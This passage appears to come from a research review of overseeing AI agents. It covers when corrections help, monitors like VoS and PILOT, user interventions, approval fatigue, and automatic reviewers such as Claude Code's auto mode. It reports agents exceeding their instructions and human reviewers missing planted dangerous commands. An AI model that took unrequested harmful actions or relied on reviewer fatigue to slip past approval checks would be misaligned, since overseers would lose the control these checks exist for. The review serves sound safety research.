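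Finding the agent's mistake is also not enough to identify the best step for a correction. In runs that a correction could rescue, the first step judged wrong was usually in the last third, but corrections helped most in the middle. Corrections at steps judged wrong also helped less than those at steps judged right. An early message may prevent a mistake that a later one would have to undo. These results complicate the advice to go back to the first bad step. Users did go back to that step in Zhou and colleagues' study, but they restarted the work from there instead of sending the agent a message and letting it continue.

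Agents also repair many mistakes without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by four agents using websites and desktop software. The agents fixed 725 of the errors, often within a few steps, and the share fixed ranged from 33% to 66% depending on the agent. A user who objects to every wrong click will therefore often interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself, although an agent that fixes an error may still fail the task.

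### A monitor with a limit on harm

Li and colleagues used their continuations to train a monitor called VoS, short for "value of steering". For each step t, it estimates

gain(t) = score with a correction at t − score without a correction.

The estimate comes from the 14 uncertainty measures and the step's position. After a run, but before anyone accepts the result, the monitor can return to the step with the highest estimated gain and correct the agent there if the estimate reaches a threshold. It can also work during a run, intervening at the first step whose estimate reaches the threshold.

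The threshold limits how many good runs the monitor disturbs. With a limit of 10%, for example, the researchers set the threshold so that only 10% of the successful training runs contain a step above it. They tried limits of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% for each setting and kept the one that gave the best training score. New runs may differ from the training runs, so the share of good runs disturbed may exceed the limit.

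The table gives the average scores on new runs. VoS always used the guidance based on common mistakes.

| Benchmark and agent | No correction | VoS during the run | VoS after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
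| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

The average gain was 7.8 points, but nearly half of the total came from Qwen's two results on ALFWorld. Without them, the average is 4.9. Part of the gain also comes from simply continuing again from the same step. Subtracting that effect reduces Gemma's improvement after ALFWorld runs from 10.7 points to 5.0 and eliminates Qwen's small gain during AppWorld runs.

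The limit on harm seems to matter, since removing it lowered VoS's gain in nine of the twelve settings, and a single correction to every run lowered Qwen's AppWorld score by 9.9 points. Learning from the measured effect of corrections also mattered. For Gemma on AppWorld, a version of VoS that learned only which runs fail scored 69.3 after the run, barely above the 69.0 without any correction.

VoS would be difficult to use in a commercial product. It needs the model's internal probabilities, and someone has to produce thousands of continuations for each new agent and kind of task. Correcting a finished run works only if the agent's actions can be undone.

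### Better correctors

Vasudev and colleagues attribute most of the harm to the agent's difficulty absorbing corrections. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) show that the corrector's skill matters too. They trained a corrector by restoring search runs to intermediate points, trying several messages at each, and rewarding those that led to better answers than no message.

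The corrector raised the search agent's average score by 1.84 points out of 100 before training and by 6.66 after training, when it sent about one message per task. In a team of five agents with different roles, the untrained corrector lowered the score by 1.04 points when it intervened on about a quarter of the turns and by 7.14 when it intervened at every handoff between agents. The trained corrector raised the score by 3.90 and 5.34 points in the same two settings. So a poor corrector does more damage the more often it intervenes, but frequent interruptions are not harmful in themselves.

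### Supervision that helped on hard tasks

The clearest examples of useful supervision come from long programming tasks. *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a supervisor follows a worker agent running on the same model, and can send guidance for the worker's next turn or stop it. In one task, the worker had to write a program to beat five others in a programming game. It spent over 20 minutes adjusting variants that kept tying. The supervisor told it to find a proven, published program and test it against the actual opponents. The worker adapted one and passed.

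With GLM-5.1, PILOT solved 71.9% of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Pi, the single-agent system it extends, solved 65.7%. With Kimi-K2.6, PILOT solved 71.3% and Pi 66.9%. PILOT also did better on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but with Kimi-K2.6 it scored lower than Pi on SWE-bench Multilingual, 73.7% to 75.9%.

These comparisons cover whole systems, so Xiao and colleagues also read the records to see where the supervisor's guidance had contributed. They credited the guidance in a successful run only if the supervisor had identified a concrete problem and the worker had solved it by following the supervisor's advice.

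| Difficulty | Successful runs aided, GLM-5.1 | Successful runs aided, Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 1.1% | 8.1% |
| Hard | 6.1% | 19.7% |

The threshold condition predicts this pattern, since hard tasks offer more failures to rescue. But the 6.1% is only about two runs, and nobody counted the runs that the supervisor spoiled. With GLM-5.1, guidance contributed to only about 1.7% of all runs, while the lead over Pi was 6.2 points. Most of that lead must come from something else, such as keeping the supervisor's view of the task free of detail, or from chance.

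A narrower check avoids the problem of spoiled runs. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked agents to produce 15 files from a made-up patient record. When an agent stopped, a program checked whether all 15 existed. If any were missing, a larger model inspected the work and reported the gaps, and the agent resumed. Each row of the table covers 50 runs.

| Size of the agent's model (parameters) | Complete before the check | Complete after it | Incomplete runs rescued |
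|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% | 61% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% | 75% |

Complete runs were left alone, so the disruption rate was zero by design and the check could only help. The recovery rate rose with model size, which fits the idea that better agents make better use of corrections, although the last figure rests on only four incomplete runs. The program checked only that the files existed, not that their contents were right. The experiment also had no comparison group that was simply told to continue, so some of the gain may come from the extra turn.

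A traveller could do the same kind of check by asking whether the agent has booked a flight, a hotel and a transfer. This takes little expertise and changes nothing if the trip is already complete.

### People step in less often and later

These results are more likely to apply to human users if people interrupt as programs do. The brain-teaser experiment in *AI Assistants Overassist* also measured this. People and four language models read a smaller model's reasoning on 30 puzzles, a few words at a time, and could step in once. The 25 people in this part of the study stepped in during 74% of trials, on average 74% of the way through the reasoning. The language models stepped in during 94% of trials, after only 24% of the reasoning.

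On the six brain teasers that the smaller model would have solved alone, people intervened 37% of the time and language models did so 72% of the time. Another 25 people read the complete reasoning before deciding whether to intervene, and they still commented on 40% of these correct solutions. But a third of their comments only praised or confirmed the answer, which should do little harm.

People may therefore avoid much of the damage in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, which came from interruptions at the very start. The overall rates imply that people stepped in on about 83% of the wrong solutions and language models on nearly all of them. By a rough calculation, if the critic on HotPotQA had been that much more selective and each interruption had had the same effect, its recovery rate would have fallen from 17% to 14% and its disruption rate from 19% to 10%. The threshold would have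 dropped from 53% to 41%, just below the agent's failure rate of 42%, so the interruptions would have roughly broken even instead of causing a clear loss.

People would still disturb more good runs than VoS, which is allowed to disturb at most 30%. Solving the brain teasers also differed greatly from supervising an agent, because the reasoning was short, nothing irreversible could happen, and the participants had no other work to do. The comparison covers when and how people stepped in, not whether their messages led to better answers.

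None of the correctors in these experiments knew anything private about the user, so the experiments don't show what is lost when a user waits to share such information. Saying "I'd pay more for a direct flight" early gives the agent information it could not have worked out, whereas an early "are you sure?" can mislead an agent that is on the right track. In Gulati and colleagues' experiment, supplying a missing goal lost most of its value after the first tenth of the run. Users who only suspect a mistake can often wait to see whether the agent fixes it, but it is better to state a known preference at once.

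## Records of use: when people step in and what their approvals catch

In the replay experiments, a program decided when to interrupt the agent and what to tell it. Recordings of people working with agents show when users themselves interrupt, what they tell the agent, and how they respond to approval prompts, which some developers see dozens of times a day.

### Taking turns with a web agent

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that lets a user and an agent take turns on the same task. The agent highlights its next action, waits up to five seconds, and goes ahead unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent and take over for some steps. The agent then continues with a record of what the user did.

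Three of the researchers tried this on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. The table gives averages per task.

| Who did the task | Success | Steps by the agent | Steps by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a user | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a user | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| A user alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

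When the agent ran on GPT-4o, users stepped in 0.73 times per task on average and performed 15.2% of the steps, and the success rate roughly doubled. They often stepped in because the agent kept repeating an invalid action or clicked something obviously wrong, such as the "Customers" tab when it was looking for an order. The reasoning used for *Plan-Then-Execute* implies that users turned at least 90% of the runs that would have failed into successes.

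That recovery rate is high partly because the users could do most of the tasks without an agent. The gain over a user working alone is more informative, and it is only 6 percentage points, or about five attempts out of 81 if each researcher did every task once. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the conditions may also have affected the results. Someone who has already watched the agent fail at a task knows where to step in.

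The larger benefit was that users performed about one step per task instead of ten. But they still had to watch the agent the whole time, which the step counts don't include. With the weaker Llama model, users did four steps per task and succeeded less often than they did alone. If an agent is bad enough, doing the task yourself may be better than repeatedly correcting it.

### Why and how 20 people stepped in

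Guo and colleagues used the same extension, again with GPT-4o, to record people outside the research team. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing, which produced 400 runs with more than 4,200 actions. On average, users performed 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task of their own. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human actions, about three times as many as these averages imply.)

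Guo and colleagues describe three reasons for stepping in:

- **Errors.** The agent chose the wrong item, acted too early or got stuck in a loop. In one run, it selected a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
- **Preferences.** The agent went against a stated or unstated preference, as with the shoes and toothpaste mentioned earlier.
- **Difficult pages.** The agent couldn't handle a drop-down menu or a captcha, or part of the page failed to load. Some users also took control in advance because they feared a mistake that they could not undo.

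The paper doesn't count how often each reason occurred, so it can't show whether users mostly supplied private information or diagnosed errors. Many of the difficulties with web pages were also specific to the agents of the time. A better browser agent would avoid some of them, but it would be no better at guessing a user's preferences, such as which toothpaste they like.

The researchers then grouped the users by how often they stepped in, how much they did, how late in the run they did it, and whether they handed the task back. "Hands-off" users hardly ever stepped in. "Collaborative" users stepped in briefly and fairly early, then let the agent continue. "Hands-on" users stepped in often and later in the run, alternating with the agent. "Takeover" users seldom stepped in, usually did so near the end, and then tended to finish the task themselves.

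The researchers chose to divide the users into four groups, and with only 20 people, a few unusual users could define a whole group. The differences still matter for design, because an early question would suit a collaborative user, while a takeover user may only need an easy way to finish the job.

### Predicting when a user will step in

Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict interventions. At each step, a model receives the earlier actions, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and predicts whether the agent should ask the user or continue. The best one, based on the open model Gemma 27B, was right on 85.3% of the test steps.

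Never asking the user would give exactly the same accuracy as the trained model, because users stepped in on only about 37 of the 251 test steps. The trained model identified about 8 of the 37 and raised about 8 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, identified about 16 but raised nearly 60 false alarms. The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4%. These are percentage points, and before training the two models were right on only 24% and 18% of steps.

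The low detection rate is unsurprising, given how little Modgil's annotators agreed about when to interrupt a coding agent. Guo and colleagues nevertheless put their models into the browser extension, so that it asked for help only when a model predicted that the user would step in. Sixteen people used this version, and their ratings of things like control, effort and how well the agent fitted their preferences were 36.8% higher on average than those for the original. For example, agreement that the agent made tasks faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

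The comparison was not randomised. The earlier ratings came from the 20 original participants, and the later ones came from four of those people and 12 new ones. The returning four may have been unusually keen, and they had more practice. The researchers attribute the gain to the predictions, but users may have liked being interrupted less. Testing a version that asked equally often, but at random moments, would have separated the two explanations. The ratings also don't measure whether people completed more tasks.

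### Why records can't show what caused success

Users step in when something seems to be going wrong, so runs with interventions are harder than average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks with no intervention. On hard tasks, users step in every time and raise the success rate from 20% to 60%. The records would show 95% success without intervention and 60% with it, so stepping in would look harmful even though it helped.

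Differences between users can mislead in the other direction, by making corrections look more useful than they are. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A language model rated how well each user knew the subject of the task. Sessions with users rated as novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusts for the kind of task, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation. Experts may give better corrections, but they also write better first instructions, so their sessions might have gone well without any corrections.

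Another problem is that corrections affect both of the ratings someone might use to judge whether correcting the agent helps. In this analysis, one sign of expertise is that the user corrects Claude more than Claude corrects the user, and the user's objections count as evidence that a session ran into trouble.

*SWE-chat*, the collection of coding sessions from open-source developers, has a similar problem. A language model rated the success of each session, and the researchers read the 50 lowest-rated ones. One of the most common patterns was a user stopping the agent before it had produced anything useful. A low rating doesn't show whether such a user ruined a good run or avoided wasted work.

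In the same collection's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to or corrected the result after about 46%. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Most corrections therefore came after the agent had finished its turn.

Code that people helped to write also had fewer apparent security flaws. Commits (saved sets of changes) written by both the user and the agent introduced 0.15 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.47 when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code. Human involvement may explain the difference, but the jointly written code may also have come from different projects or more careful developers. An agent developer could test this by offering a checkpoint in a random half of sessions and comparing the finished work from both halves, including sessions where the user ignored the checkpoint.

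### People reject plans far more often than commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its approval prompts for single actions.

The difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans. A plan describes the whole approach in plain language while it is still easy to change. A prompt for a single command may interrupt other work with a line of code whose purpose is unclear. In the larger study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. They may see the plan as their responsibility and the commands as the agent's.

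Some experienced developers say they prefer this arrangement. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, likewise suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start.

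But users may reject plans more often than commands for reasons other than how carefully they read them. A plan contains many decisions, so there is more to object to. Rejecting a plan may mean asking for only a small change, and people who ask for a plan may already intend to revise it. The plan that follows a rejection may also be no better, since participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* made some good plans worse.

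The 97% approval rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many commands were dangerous. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic reviewer at OpenAI approves about 99% of the actions it checks. Programs don't get tired, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that human reviewers are fatigued.

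Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts burdensome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which permits almost anything a program can do.

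Experienced users rely on approval prompts even less, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other new users from the start.

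### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Measuring what approvals catch requires knowing which actions are bad, so Anthropic planted a bad action in a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by an outside research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew the study was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

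The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic check, a language model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Combining the published counts gives the full breakdown:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If people and the automatic check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person who reviews prompts this way would have improved on the automatic check by less than one percentage point, because people caught only about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed.

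The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell during long sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed the same.

The testers in the trial weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Their main incentive was presumably to finish the task. A developer has a much better reason to stop a command that would delete their own company's database. On the other hand, the commands in the trial were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to recognise.

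Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different groups of testers. If the timing was not random, those who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through them fastest. The trial also doesn't show how many safe commands either reviewer would have blocked, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

More fundamentally, stopping a dangerous command is a different outcome from completing a task well, so the trial provides no recovery or disruption rate in the sense used for finished tasks. For the Lisbon trip, a safety check might stop the agent from sending passport details to an unknown website. It would have no reason to stop the agent from booking the 6 a.m. flight via Madrid, because the user did ask for a flight.

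### Does fatigue explain the missed commands?

The usual explanation is *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a central weakness of approving actions one by one. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports the same view from a senior security engineer at Amazon.

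Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes beyond a single tiring session. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. A developer who no longer writes much code may gradually lose the skill to judge the agent's code.

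They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals as a sign of good work, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a short, confident summary. The agents then produce more output like this, which makes users even less likely to review it carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs permission to act while its plan is still unfolding. The distinction is reasonable, but much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, other uses of AI and people's own accounts. The Anthropic trial is evidence of a decline within a session, but not of a lasting loss of skill.

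If attention does run out, asking more often can be less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. As a rough example based on the trial's figures, suppose an agent shows 100 prompts in a session, with the dangerous commands spread evenly among them. The user stops 17% of the dangerous commands in the first half and 5% in the second, or 11% overall. If a filter cut the prompts to 50, the user would stop 17% of the dangerous commands still shown. The user would then stop more dangerous commands in total, as long as the filter let through at least 65% of them to the user.

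Even so, the user would approve five out of six dangerous commands. Fatigue within the session can't explain that, because the testers missed about as many at the start. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood the commands or cared about the test environment. Breaks and shorter sessions would probably help only a little with any of these.

An experiment with everyday tasks also shows that fewer prompts don't always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, and an automatic reviewer decided for another. A third group set rules in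 advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked fewer of the unwanted actions. Its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action and 14.5 points lower than the automatic reviewer's. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

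Yan compared complete designs, so it is unclear why people with fewer prompts approved more. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. The published counts imply that people who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. That could be because the simulated day was short, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, which gave people much more reason to stay alert than a rare danger would.

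Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies that don't require agents to ask for approval less often. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, or ask users to record their own decision before they see its recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks and let people do some work without AI so that they keep their skills. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did in its trial. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

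### Automatic checks in place of prompts

The trial was part of Anthropic's case for making the automatic check, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code in August 2026. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the same default would apply in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week.

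The October change affects many people who don't write code, but the published figures come only from Claude Code. Anthropic says it has also strengthened the check in other apps, and the check may work as well there. However, reviewing an email to a client requires different judgments from reviewing a shell command.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary use than the trial, but a language model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so people who approve actions manually may do riskier work.

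Automatic review rarely interrupted users in a snapshot from OpenAI, in which Trębacz and colleagues follow 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. The other 720 would each have prompted the user for approval in manual mode. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected 7. The agent found another way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

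Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports more frequent interruptions. Its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). The companies count different things, so these figures can't be used to rank the products. They also measure convenience more than accuracy, because a low blocking rate is good only if the approved actions were safe.

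### What people should still review

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that a company's customers depend on), even though people did much worse than the automatic check in the trial.

The check's own failures are one reason for the advice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests in which an earlier version allowed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

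The automatic check is weakest at working out what the user meant by an instruction such as "clean up". Users already know what they meant, so they have an advantage there, provided that they read the prompt. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the automatic check is arguably a step backwards. The trial tested people clicking through routine prompts, so it provides little evidence about how well an engineer would review one planned change to a live database.

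The case for human review is therefore strongest when checkpoints are few and show the consequences clearly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests running low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and blocking some entirely. It also recommends showing users what an action will change and giving them a way to undo mistakes. For the Lisbon trip, the agent would search and compare without prompts, then show one page before payment with the flight times, total price and refund terms. The user could notice the 6 a.m. departure there, which they might easily miss if they had to approve thirty separate clicks.
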